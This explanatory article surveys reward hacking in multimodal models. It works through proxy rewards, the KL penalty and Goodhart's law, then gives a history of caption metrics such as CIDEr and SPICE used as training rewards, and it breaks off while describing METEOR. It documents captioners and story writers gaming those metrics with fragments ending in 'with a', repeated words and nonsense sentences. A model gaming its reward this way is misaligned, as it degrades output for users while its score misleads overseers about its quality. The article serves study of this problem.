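# Reward hacking and the gap between hand-written rewards and human judgement in multimodal tasks

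## Hand-written rewards and the judgements they stand in for

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning model's training score rises but what its designers wanted does not improve, or gets worse. The term is used in reinforcement learning, where a model produces an output, receives a score for it, and is adjusted to score higher in future. Developers train language models this way, and also multimodal models, which take in or produce images, sound or video as well as text. A multimodal model may caption a photograph, tell a story about it, draw a picture from a sentence, or answer a question about a chart. Someone has to supply the score for each of these tasks, but people want relevant captions and imaginative stories, and there is no agreed formula for either.

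### One photograph, four captions

*Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 works, describes training in terms that fit both text and pictures. The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt and the steps so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next step. In text, a step is a token, which is a word or part of one; in a picture, it can be a patch of pixels or one stage in the gradual removal of noise. When the steps are complete, a reward function scores the resulting output, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more probable.

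An invented case makes this concrete. A photograph shows a dog in mid-air, its jaws closing on a frisbee, with a tree and a bench behind. The designer's reward is one point for each of the words "dog", "frisbee", "tree" and "bench" that appears in the caption. The policy samples four captions:

- "A dog jumps for a frisbee" scores 2.
- "A dog sits by a bench" scores 2.
- "Dog frisbee tree bench" scores 4.
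- "A border collie plucks the disc out of the air" scores 0.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for this work, compares each score with the others from the same prompt. The advantage of output $i$, which sets how hard training pushes it up or down, is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The mean reward is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the noun list gets +1.41, the collie sentence gets −1.41, and the other two captions get 0. Training therefore makes the noun list more likely and the collie sentence less likely, and it treats the accurate sentence about jumping the same as the false one about sitting. Over thousands of photographs, this teaches the captioner to list nouns.

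The word count is the proxy reward, the computable score that training maximises. It stands in for the true objective, here the considered judgement of people who look at the photograph and read the caption. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write $r^{\star}(x,y)$ for the true objective and $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ for the proxy, where $x$ is the input and $y$ the output. They call a reward misspecified when $\tilde{r}$ does not rank outputs in the same order as $r^{\star}$. They also define a "proxy gap", $r^{\star} - \tilde{r}$, and say reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts probability towards outputs that maximise $\tilde{r}$ but degrade $r^{\star}$. The ordering condition is more useful than the proxy gap, because a proxy exactly three points above the true objective for every output would have a large gap but do no harm. Reward hacking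 should also include cases where the proxy rises while the true objective stays flat, since the higher score reflects no improvement in the output.

The word count scores the noun list too high and the collie sentence, arguably the best of the four, too low. Training on it makes noun lists more common, so anyone who reads the trained model's captions will notice that error. Training also makes sentences like the one about the collie rarer, but a reader who sees only the trained model's dull captions can't tell that livelier ones used to appear. A designer can find the first error by inspecting the highest-scoring captions. Finding the second requires starting with captions that people like and checking how the reward scores them.

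### The KL penalty

Training that maximises only expected reward does nothing to preserve what the model could do before. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that when a single output has the highest reward, the optimal policy puts all its probability on that output. They call this distribution collapse and stress that it is a separate problem from a bad reward, since even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would produce it. Few people want a model that always tells the same story, however good the story is. They list video captioning and story generation among the tasks in which researchers had already observed such degeneration.

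The usual remedy subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta, \pi_0).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters and $J(\theta)$ for the quantity that training maximises. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with those parameters, and $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}$ means the average over outputs $x$ drawn from it, so the first term is the expected proxy reward. $\pi_0$ is a frozen reference copy of the starting model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is most often a model that has already been through instruction tuning, though an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning can serve. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

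$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x) - \log \pi_0(x)\right].$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the starting model is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the policy more often produces outputs that were rare under the starting model. If the starting model wrote the noun list one time in a hundred and the policy writes it half the time, each appearance contributes log 50, or about 3.9. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with $\beta = 0$ the objective does not depend on the starting model. In language models, the penalty usually accrues token by token, while the reward arrives once, at the end of the output, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

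Korbak and colleagues also give the policy that maximises this objective in closed form:

$$\pi^{*}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\exp\left(r(x)/\beta\right),$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose, to keep the sum small, that the four captions are the only possible ones and that the starting model produces them with the probabilities in the first row. The formula then gives the rest.

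| | Dog jumps (reward 2) | Dog sits (reward 2) | Noun list (reward 4) | Collie (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 29% | 1% | 20% |
| β = 2 | 56% | 33% | 3% | 8% |
| β = 1 | 56% | 33% | 8% | 3% |
| β = 0.5 | 37% | 22% | 41% | 0.3% |
| β = 0.25 | 1.6% | 0.9% | 97% | under 0.1% |

Cutting $\beta$ from 1 to 0.25 turns the noun list from an occasional problem into nearly everything the model writes. The collie sentence becomes less likely in every row, and the false caption about sitting becomes a little more likely at the higher settings, because the penalty contains no information about which captions people like. It keeps the policy close to the starting model, including its mistakes. The penalty is still useful because, as *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) explains for language models, it helps stop the policy from drifting into text that earns a high reward but reads as poor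 or unnatural. A larger $\beta$ gives more of this protection but slows learning, including the learning that the designers wanted.

Timing matters as well as strength. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) illustrates the typical course, in which the proxy reward and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward drops while the proxy keeps rising. Training past that point is overoptimisation. Outside an experiment nobody can plot the true reward, so developers ask people to judge samples, or they watch a held-out metric (a score not used in training) and stop when it falls.

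This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once they are used for control. The familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, through Keith Hoskin and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, as *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) counted Goodhart's law among the sources of reward hacking: a designer picks an objective that correlates with success, and the correlation breaks under strong optimisation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives one reason, which is that the correlation held among typical cases and strong optimisation leads to atypical ones. The correlation can also break because the measure does not cause the success it correlates with.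 In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long, but selecting for length then yields long answers that are no more informative. "Law" is too strong a word for this pattern, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that over-optimising may be harmful or merely useless, depending on how heavy the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal is.

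### Where the number comes from

Rewards for multimodal models come from four kinds of source, and the simplest is a fixed rule. BLEU, a score first used in machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. Wu and colleagues list it among the rules developers have used to train vision-language models, along with exact-match answers and intersection over union, which is the area where a predicted box and the correct box overlap divided by the total area they cover. Other rules count objects, rewarding a picture of "three cups" if a detector finds three cups. A rule that checks the output against a known answer is usually called a verifiable reward. Despite the name, models can exploit such rewards. Wang and colleagues report models that inflated their hit rate at locating objects by drawing boxes around the entire image.

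Designers can also write a formula that combines ready-made scorers. Wu and colleagues describe UniRL, a system trained jointly on visual question answering, captioning and image generation. Its reward combines the correctness of the text, the aesthetic quality of the picture, and how well the two match according to CLIP, a network that learned to pair images with captions. Even when the components are neural networks, a person chose them and decided how to combine them.

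A preference reward model is trained on human choices rather than written by hand. People compare two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. A network $R$ learns to predict their choices by modelling the probability that output A beats output B as $\sigma(R(A) - R(B))$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if A leads by 2, it is about 88 per cent. ImageReward and the Human Preference Score apply this method to generated images.

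The remaining option is a model judge, a general vision-language model that receives the photograph, the caption and an instruction such as "mark the relevance of this caption out of ten". Wu and colleagues have a category for scorers that reason over image and text together, and give UnifiedReward as an example. Model judges are harder to distinguish from preference models once developers train them on human comparisons. Wang and colleagues warn that this kind of reward inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases.

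Fixed rules and formulas of ready-made scorers count as hand-written rewards because a designer settled them in advance. People also call such rewards crisp. *Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can't Have Crisp Definitions*, a forum post whose author has low confidence in it, contrasts crisp mathematical definitions with fuzzy concepts such as cooperation or human values, and suggests that a crisp definition that fits one setting may well not fit another. For a reward, crisp means only that the specification is complete and a computer can evaluate it, both of which are fully true of the noun count for the dog photograph.

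Exact, fixed rules have practical advantages. Anyone can read one and see what it rewards, and it always gives the same output the same score. Wu and colleagues also credit verifiable rewards with much lower annotation costs than supervised training and better results on captioning and locating objects. When a task has one right answer, a designer would need a good reason to use anything other than a fixed rule.

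### Relevance and creativity

A photograph usually has more than one correct description. The collie sentence and the plain sentence about a dog jumping are both true but share almost no words. A rule based on word overlap can compare a caption with several references and take the best match, which helps, but any finite set leaves out most of the good captions people might write.

Relevance also depends on the reader's purpose. Someone looking for a lost collie needs to know the breed and the colour of the collar. The picture desk of a sports paper cares about the leap, and the parks department about the broken slat in the bench. A reward that takes only a photograph and a caption as inputs has no information about the reader, so its design assumes a particular reader, usually one nobody deliberately chose.

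Creativity has a standard definition. *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories* defines it as the ability to produce work that is both original and adapted to the constraints of the domain or task, and other authors describe it as novelty together with value or appropriateness. Both parts are necessary. In *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, a study of word associations, the instructions to raters allowed a novel response to be "completely unrelated to the noun" it answered, so a random word could earn full marks for novelty. An appropriate response only had to be comprehensible and accessible, which a cliché easily is. The instructions treated creativity as the combination of novelty and appropriateness, along with cleverness and non-obviousness. A designer who wants to turn this definition into a formula has to measure both originality and appropriateness, then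 decide how far originality can make up for a lack of appropriateness.

Psychologists mostly don't write that formula. They commonly use Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique, which *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* describes step by step. The task must be open-ended and result in a product that people can judge. Judges with experience in the field rate the products independently and in random order, comparing them with each other instead of with a fixed standard. They rate technical quality and aesthetic appeal as well as creativity. *Anodal tDCS to Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, a study of jazz improvisers, notes that the method doesn't depend on a single theory of creativity or require comparing a student with Miles Davis. *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions* uses a similar procedure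 for pictures because conceptual definitions of creativity are hard to translate into assessment criteria.

The panels do not always agree. In *The Effect of Sadness on Visual Artistic Creativity in Non-Artists*, three judges rated drawings from 0 to 4 and reached an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters, of 0.92 for creativity. The judges were psychology students who had taken a 20-hour training on models of creativity, which may explain some of their agreement. Agreement was much lower in *Relationships among creativity indices*, where five experts and teachers rated haiku that undergraduates had written in half an hour. It was below 0.20, and the researchers dropped the ratings from their analysis. For some kinds of work, then, the true objective is itself poorly defined, and a reward that matched one expert's taste exactly would still not match another's.

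The panel method also reveals a problem that better measurement would not fix, which is that judges rate each product against the others in front of them, while a reward for a generator usually scores one output at a time. A witty caption therefore gets the same score the thousandth time it appears as it did the first, though by then no panel would call it original.

People expect, without saying so, that a caption will be grammatical and that a violinist in a picture will have five fingers on each hand. Hand-written rewards rarely include these requirements because the starting model already meets them most of the time. Wang and colleagues describe the consequence as compression, meaning that the score maps many different outputs to the same number. A rule that counts cups gives the same score to three cups on a table and three cups held in a seven-fingered hand. If the second picture scores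 slightly higher on another term in the reward, training moves the model towards it. The examples that Wang and colleagues collect from image generators include asymmetrical faces, illogically duplicated objects, and gigantic text overlays that satisfy a reward for legible writing at the expense of realism.

Designers can add a reward term for hands once they have seen enough bad ones. Until then, the KL penalty is often the only part of the objective that favours intact hands, and it does so only because the starting model usually drew them. A single coefficient, $\beta$, therefore scales the penalty on bad anatomy, bad grammar and every improvement the designers hoped to get from training.

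## 2014 to 2017: image-caption metrics become training targets

Image captioning was an early large-scale trial of hand-written rewards. In 2014 researchers designed a score for comparing captioning systems, and over the next three years they began training the systems to raise it. Most captioners of the time were recurrent neural networks, which write one word at a time while keeping a summary of the words so far. They had vocabularies of roughly 10,000 words and usually learned from one dataset, MS COCO, which holds about 123,000 photographs with at least five human captions each. These systems are now obsolete, and their scores are a poor guide to what current vision-language models can do. The exploits from their training are still worth studying because the rewards were simple enough to trace most exploits to a term in a formula.

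### How CIDEr scores a caption

Comparing captioning systems by reading thousands of captions is slow, so researchers borrowed BLEU and METEOR from machine translation and ROUGE from summarisation, which score a caption by the wording it shares with human-written ones. *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) proposed a score designed for captions, Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation, which is high when a caption resembles what most people wrote about the same picture.

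The calculation first reduces words to their stems, so that "fishes" and "fishing" both become "fish". It then lists each caption's n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words, for $n$ from one to four. Each n-gram $k$ in a caption $s$ gets a weight:

$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)}\,\log\frac{N}{N_k}.$$

Here $h_k(s)$ is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the caption, so the fraction is its share of the caption's n-grams. $N$ is the number of images in the dataset, and $N_k$ is the number whose reference captions contain the n-gram. A word that appears in the reference captions for every image gets a weight of zero, since log 1 is zero, and rare words get large weights.

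The weights for n-grams of one length form a vector $g^n$. CIDEr compares the vector of the candidate caption $c$ with that of each of the $m$ references $s_j$ by taking the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when the captions share no weighted n-grams. The final score averages over references and then over the four lengths:

$$\text{CIDEr}(c,S) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}.$$

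Suppose that a photograph has one reference, "A dog catches a frisbee", in an invented dataset of 1,000 images. The word "a" appears in the references for all 1,000 images, "dog" for 100, and "catch", "grab" and "frisbee" for 10 each. With logarithms to base 10, the rarity weights are 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2. (The base of the logarithm and the division by caption length both cancel in the cosine, so the table leaves the division out.)

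| | a | dog | catch | grab | frisbee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: "A dog catches a frisbee" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "A dog grabs a frisbee" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "A dog a frisbee a frisbee" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

For single words, the true caption scores 5 / (3 × 3), or 0.56, and the repetitive string scores 9 / (3 × √17), or 0.73. For pairs of words, if "a dog" has a weight of 1, other pairs found in references have a weight of 2, and pairs found in no reference, such as "frisbee a", have a weight of 3, the true caption scores 0.38 and the repetitive string 0.42. Neither shares a three-word sequence with the reference, so the remaining two terms are zero, and the true caption's final score is 0.24 while the string's is 0.29. A synonym such as "grabs" lowers a caption's score just as a false word would, and a second "frisbee" raises it by giving more weight to an existing match.

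To test CIDEr, Vedantam and colleagues collected 50 captions for each of 1,000 photographs and asked crowd workers which of two candidate captions was more similar to a reference. With 48 references, CIDEr matched the workers' choices 84 per cent of the time. When humans had written both candidates, it matched 99.7 per cent of the time if one caption described a different picture, but only 72 per cent if both were correct.

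The workers judged similarity rather than quality, and the paper acknowledges that the caption people like best is often unlike the one people typically write. The instructions to the caption writers also favoured typical descriptions by asking for ones that others were likely to give. A sentence about a border collie plucking a disc out of the air would, by design, score poorly on this measure.

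### CIDEr-D

Vedantam and colleagues also warned that anyone who optimised a system for a metric might get sentences that scored well and read badly. They offered a hardened version, CIDEr-D, with three changes:

$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n(c,S)=\frac{10}{m}\sum_{j} e^{-\frac{(l(c)-l(s_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}}\;\frac{\min\left(g^n(c),g^n(s_j)\right)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}.$$

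The revised metric drops stemming, because under the original a caption could use the wrong form of a verb or noun without losing points. The exponential is a length penalty, where $l$ counts words and $\sigma$ is 6. It prevents a caption from scoring well by repeating safe words over a long sentence. A caption could still repeat safe words until it reached the right length, so the minimum in the numerator clips the counts so that a word that occurs once in the reference earns credit only once.

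In the example, clipping halves the credit for "frisbee" in the repetitive string. With the factor of 10, the true caption scores 2.35 and the string 1.57, so they are now in the right order. The length penalty has almost no effect because the string is only one word too long.

CIDEr-D's rankings had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the original CIDEr, which means the hardened version kept nearly all the behaviour that the tests had supported. But the correlation was measured on sentences that nobody had optimised against either metric, so it does not show how reliable CIDEr-D would be as a training target.

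### Self-critical sequence training

Captioning networks were originally trained to predict the next word of a human caption, given the photograph and the preceding words. Researchers saw two problems with this. The first, called exposure bias, was that a captioner in use has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, but had been trained only to continue human captions. The second was that training maximised the probability of human words, while researchers judged the results by CIDEr or BLEU. Ordinary gradient training cannot use those metrics directly, because they are calculated from finished captions and do not change smoothly with the network's parameters.

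Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the finished caption. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, described a procedure that became standard for captioners:

1. Train the captioner by imitation to give it a reasonable start.
2. For a photograph, sample a caption $w^s$ at random from the captioner's word probabilities and compute its CIDEr-D score, $r(w^s)$.
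3. Have the captioner write a second caption $\hat{w}$ greedily, always taking the most probable next word, and compute $r(\hat{w})$.
4. Move the parameters $\theta$ in the direction $\left(r(w^s)-r(\hat{w})\right)\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s)$, where $p_\theta(w^s)$ is the probability of the sampled caption and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction that raises it fastest.

Training makes a sampled caption more likely if it scores higher than the greedy caption and less likely if it scores lower. The greedy caption's score serves as a baseline, like the group average in GRPO. Subtracting it makes the updates less noisy without changing the expected update, and researchers don't have to train a second network to predict scores. The baseline also matches how the system will be used, since the finished system would produce the greedy caption.

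The frisbee example shows how a fault in the metric affects training. If the greedy caption is "A dog grabs a frisbee" and the sample is "A dog a frisbee a frisbee", CIDEr-D gives the sample a weight of −0.78, and training makes it less likely. Under the original CIDEr, on the same scale, the weight would be +0.52, and training would make the repetition more common. The objective is the expected reward alone, with no KL penalty, so nothing in it keeps the captioner close to the human captions it first imitated.

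On the public MS COCO test server, a combination of four such captioners raised the best CIDEr score from 104.9 to 114.7. (By convention these figures are the score times 100, so 114.7 means 1.147 on a scale that runs to 10.) Rennie and colleagues also trained a simpler captioner on each metric in turn:

| Score | Imitation only | Trained on CIDEr | Trained on BLEU | Trained on ROUGE-L | Trained on METEOR |
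|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 90.9 | 106.3 | 94.4 | 97.7 | 80.5 |
| BLEU-4 | 28.6 | 31.9 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 25.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 52.3 | 54.3 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 51.3 |
| METEOR | 24.1 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 24.5 | 25.9 |

Training on each metric gave the best score on that metric. Training on METEOR lowered the other three scores below those of the imitation-trained captioner. Training on CIDEr raised all four scores, and the gains on the three metrics not used as the reward made a good case for CIDEr at the time.

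Researchers generally believed that training on the test metric removed a mismatch between training and evaluation. *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) restated this view, saying that imitation optimises one quantity while evaluation measures another, and that reinforcement learning brings the two together. Such training does remove that mismatch, but the one between the metric and human judgement remains. Researchers can no longer detect it from the test score, because the captioner has learned to raise that same score.

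### Captions that stop at "with a"

Rennie and colleagues found an exploit in their own reward, which at first ignored the end-of-sentence marker. Fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gain in the metric, despite the clipping and length penalty in CIDEr-D. When they counted the marker as a word, unfinished captions scored much lower, and they reported that this completely solved the problem.

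Unfinished captions reappeared in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018), where 46 per cent of the captions from one self-critical model ended in phrases like "with a", "on a" or "of a". The imitation-trained versions produced no such endings. One caption, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", had a CIDEr score of 160.1. Gao and colleagues note that standard metric calculations ignore the end marker. Guo, Chang and colleagues may have used the usual scoring code as their reward, which would have allowed the problem to return.

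These endings raise the score because many reference captions continue with "with a" or "on a" and an object. *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (2021) attributes the pattern to CIDEr training, which penalises short captions and gives common phrases little weight. A model that cannot reliably predict the next object can therefore add common words at little risk to its score. Under the CIDEr-D formula, a caption two words shorter than its reference loses about 5 per cent of its score, and adding "with a" restores it.

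In Guo and colleagues' experiments, self-critical training raised the simpler captioner's CIDEr score from 89.8 to 101.8, and cutting off the bad endings lowered it to 96.1. By this estimate, the endings accounted for nearly half of the 12-point gain. This slightly overstates their share, because the cut captions are shorter than complete ones would have been, but about 6 points of the gain remained. In the attention-based captioner, cutting the endings lowered BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR as well as CIDEr. Those three metrics were not used in training, but they had also rewarded the bad endings because they compared words with the same references as CIDEr.

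Their fix let the captioner pick a word during training only if the resulting three- or four-word sequence occurred at least five times in the training captions. This cut the options at each step from more than 9,000 words to 56 on average and eliminated bad endings. Volunteers then compared captions from the four-word version with self-critical ones for 200 images. They preferred the restricted captioner 400 times and the self-critical one 251 times, and called the other 349 comparisons even. The restricted captioner nevertheless scored lower on the test server, 104.7 against 109.3, even though 73 per cent of the self-critical captioner's captions there had bad endings.

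### Lost variety

Self-critical training also narrowed the range of captions that models wrote. Guo and colleagues found that 59 per cent of the self-critical captioner's captions did not appear word for word in the training data, compared with 78 per cent for their restricted captioner, even though the restricted one could use only familiar phrases. *Partial Off-Policy Learning* (2021) states more generally that reinforcement learning made captions more accurate but seriously reduced their diversity.

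Rennie and colleagues give an example of how far the narrowing can go, though they present it as a gain in confidence. For a photograph of a bird, their imitation-trained captioners gave "a white bird flying over a body of water" an average log-probability of −0.455 per word. Self-critical training raised this to −0.025, which increased the probability of the whole nine-word caption from about 2 per cent to about 80 per cent. The caption is accurate, so the change doesn't lower the leaderboard score. But someone who asks for another description will usually get the same one. Korbak and colleagues later analysed this distribution collapse.

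In *Meta Learning for Image Captioning*, Li, Chen and Liu (2019) called these defects a "reward hacking problem". They were especially concerned with what captions claimed and how well they distinguished one picture from another. They trained the model on the reward and on human captions at the same time, so that imitation continued to counter the pressure to optimize the metric.

### SPICE and SPIDEr

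Other researchers tried a better metric, SPICE, introduced in 2016. It parses a caption into a scene graph, a list of objects with their attributes and relations, and compares it with a graph built from the reference captions. The comparison ignores word order and phrasing, so "a dog grabs a frisbee" can earn credit for the dog and the frisbee wherever they appear in the sentence. SPICE matched human ratings better than the older metrics did, and it ranked human captions above machine captions. On the older metrics, people scored lower than the systems that won the 2015 MS COCO challenge.

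Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, trained a captioner on SPICE. To estimate the value of each word the captioner chose, they completed the caption several times at random and averaged the scores. The optimisation worked, but the captions were terrible. For a picture of a fire engine, the trained captioner described a double-decker bus and continued "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus". Grammar has little effect on SPICE scores, and the metric also accepts duplicate entries in the list of facts, as the 2021 review points out.

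Liu and colleagues distinguished two requirements for a caption metric, and both apply to any proxy reward. Captions that people consider good should score highly, and captions that score highly should be ones that people consider good. SPICE met the first requirement but not the second. A correlation study on ordinary captions can miss this failure because few of them repeat a phrase such as "with a bus" up to the length limit.

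The researchers' solution, SPIDEr, is a reward that gives equal weight to SPICE for content and CIDEr for fluency. They compared it with a weighted sum of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE by training the same captioner on each. Three raters experienced in judging captions marked each caption as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the researchers counted the share that a majority rated better than bad. With imitation training, the share was 38 per cent on 492 test images. Training on either reward did significantly better, and SPIDEr beat the weighted sum by 4 percentage points even though it scored lower on every metric in that sum. Human captions for a separate set of images reached 87 per cent.

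These ratings are the best evidence from the period in favour of hand-written rewards. Training on an imperfect metric produced captions that people judged better than those from imitation, and a more carefully designed metric improved them further. The raters' definitions covered correctness, specificity and completeness, so the ratings measure relevance but not whether people enjoyed reading the captions. *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning* (2019) found that SPIDEr and CIDEr were the two best rewards overall, but noted that SPICE, a component of SPIDEr, was very slow to compute.

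### Longer captions and CIDEr-R

CIDEr-D's defences against gaming suited the captions in MS COCO, which average 10.5 words and vary little in length. *CIDEr-R* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2021) applied self-critical training to a Portuguese dataset of Instagram pictures with descriptions for blind and partially sighted users. Each picture had one reference description, and these averaged 38 words with a standard deviation of 27. The trained captioner described one aerial photograph as "foto aérea aérea aérea" (aerial aerial aerial photo) and later used "casas casas" (houses houses) twice.

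CIDEr-D's designers added a length penalty to discourage repetition, but it encouraged captioners to repeat words when the reference was long. With a 38-word reference, a sound 13-word description keeps less than 0.02 per cent of its score after the penalty. If the captioner pads the description to 30 words with repeated words, it keeps 41 per cent. Clipping denies extra credit for the repeated words, and they dilute the match somewhat, but that loss is tiny compared with the gain from the added length.

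CIDEr-R replaces the fixed penalty with one that scales with the reference's length, $\exp\left(-(l(c)-l(s))^2/l(s)^2\right)$, and adds a separate penalty for using a word more or less often than the reference does. A random search gave weights of 0.8 for repetition and 0.2 for length. With these weights, the 13-word description keeps about 92 per cent of its score before any penalty for repetition.

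dos Santos and colleagues also wrote test cases to expose weaknesses in the metrics. One was a jumble containing "sitting on the on on on", which CIDEr-D scored at 201.1 when five correct captions for the same picture scored between 7.5 and 54.7. CIDEr-R lowered the jumble to 129.6, and two of the five correct captions beat it. This is an improvement, but three correct captions still lost to nonsense.

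Using CIDEr-R as the reward gave shorter captions with less repetition. Where a captioner trained on CIDEr-D produced "a black and white cat sitting in a mirror looking in a mirror", one trained on CIDEr-R produced "a cat sitting in front of a mirror". On the Portuguese dataset, captioners trained on CIDEr-R scored lower on CIDEr-D, ROUGE, METEOR and BLEU, so the evidence for it there comes mainly from reading the captions. A captioner trained on CIDEr-R could still add details that were not in the reference. It named the city in the aerial photograph as Brasília, and the one trained on CIDEr-D named it as Florianópolis, but the reference mentioned neither.

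More recent work has moved away from rewarding resemblance to reference captions. *CCCaption* (2026) treats the photograph and the caption as two sets of facts. One reward measures how many of the photograph's facts the caption covers, and the other measures how many of the caption's facts the photograph supports. A true sentence about a collie could score well on the second reward without sharing a word with any human caption. Because both rewards count facts, a dull but accurate inventory could score well on both.

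## 2018 and 2019: story-writing models trained on word-overlap scores

Stories are harder to score by word overlap than captions, because two good stories about the same photographs may share hardly any phrases. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *No Metrics Are Perfect*, trained a story-writing model on four overlap metrics in turn. Training on METEOR or ROUGE-L produced nonsense with high scores, while training on BLEU or CIDEr barely changed the scores.

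### Five photographs, five stories

The data came from VIST, the dataset that Huang, Ferraro and colleagues (2016) presented in *Visual Storytelling*. They searched the photo site Flickr for albums of events such as birthdays and graduations. Crowd workers picked at least five photographs from an album and wrote a story about them, with a sentence or phrase for each photograph. Other workers wrote new stories for sequences the first group had picked. VIST covers 10,117 albums and about 211,000 photographs, with five stories per album.

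Wang and colleagues show how far the stories can diverge. Captions for one photograph describe two children with backpacks sitting on a porch. In one story, a brother and sister are excited about their first day of school. In another, the brother does not want to talk to his sister, and then they make up. The photograph shows neither the school nor the quarrel.

Huang and colleagues wanted a metric for quick comparisons between systems. They asked five workers to rate each of 3,000 human stories by how much they would like to use a story like it to share the photographs with friends. The correlation with these ratings was 0.08 for BLEU and 0.22 for METEOR, so even METEOR accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the ratings. They recommended METEOR as the best of the metrics they tried, but called human judgement the most reliable measure.

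METEOR gave sensible results in their own experiments. Their first system, which wrote lines like "This is a picture of a dog", scored 23.1, and the score rose to 31.4 as they made the stories less repetitive and tied them more closely to the photographs. But they had not trained any of these systems to raise METEOR. Six years later, *Knowledge-enriched Attention Network with Group-wise Semantic for Visual Storytelling* (2022) still used METEOR as its main indicator, citing the metric's "high correlation" with human evaluation.

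### Four rewards for the same model

Wang and colleagues used a model that encodes the five photographs and writes a sentence for each. They first trained it to imitate human stories, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using one metric as the reward. The scores are again multiplied by 100. BLEU-1 counts matching single words, and BLEU-4 counts matching sequences of up to four words.

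| Score | Imitation only | Trained on METEOR | Trained on ROUGE-L | Trained on BLEU | Trained on CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 34.8 | 40.2 | 27.0 | 34.6 | 34.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 29.7 | 30.0 | 33.8 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| BLEU-1 | 62.3 | 68.1 | 58.1 | 62.1 | 61.9 |
| BLEU-4 | 13.7 | 6.8 | 0 | 13.9 | 13.8 |
| CIDEr | 8.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 8.9 | 8.1 |

Training on METEOR raised that score by more than 5 points, but the stories contained sentences such as "We had a great time to have a lot of the" and "The and it were to be the." CIDEr fell from 8.7 to 1.2, while BLEU-1 rose by almost 6 points and ROUGE-L rose slightly. A developer using either of the latter two as the held-out metric would have concluded that the stories were improving.

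### How nonsense scores well on METEOR and ROUGE-L

Denkowski and Lavie (2014), in *Meteor Universal*, describe how METEOR works. It pairs words in the candidate text with words in a reference, accepting synonyms and paraphrases as well as exact matches. Precision $P$ is the share of the candidate's words that have a match, and recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that have one. Function words such as "the" and "of" count a third as much as content words. With the English settings, the score is

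$$\text{METEOR}=\left(1-0.6\left(\frac{ch}{m}\right)^{0.2}\right)\frac{PR}{0.85P+0.15R},$$

where $m$ is the number of matched words and $ch$ is the number of unbroken runs they form.

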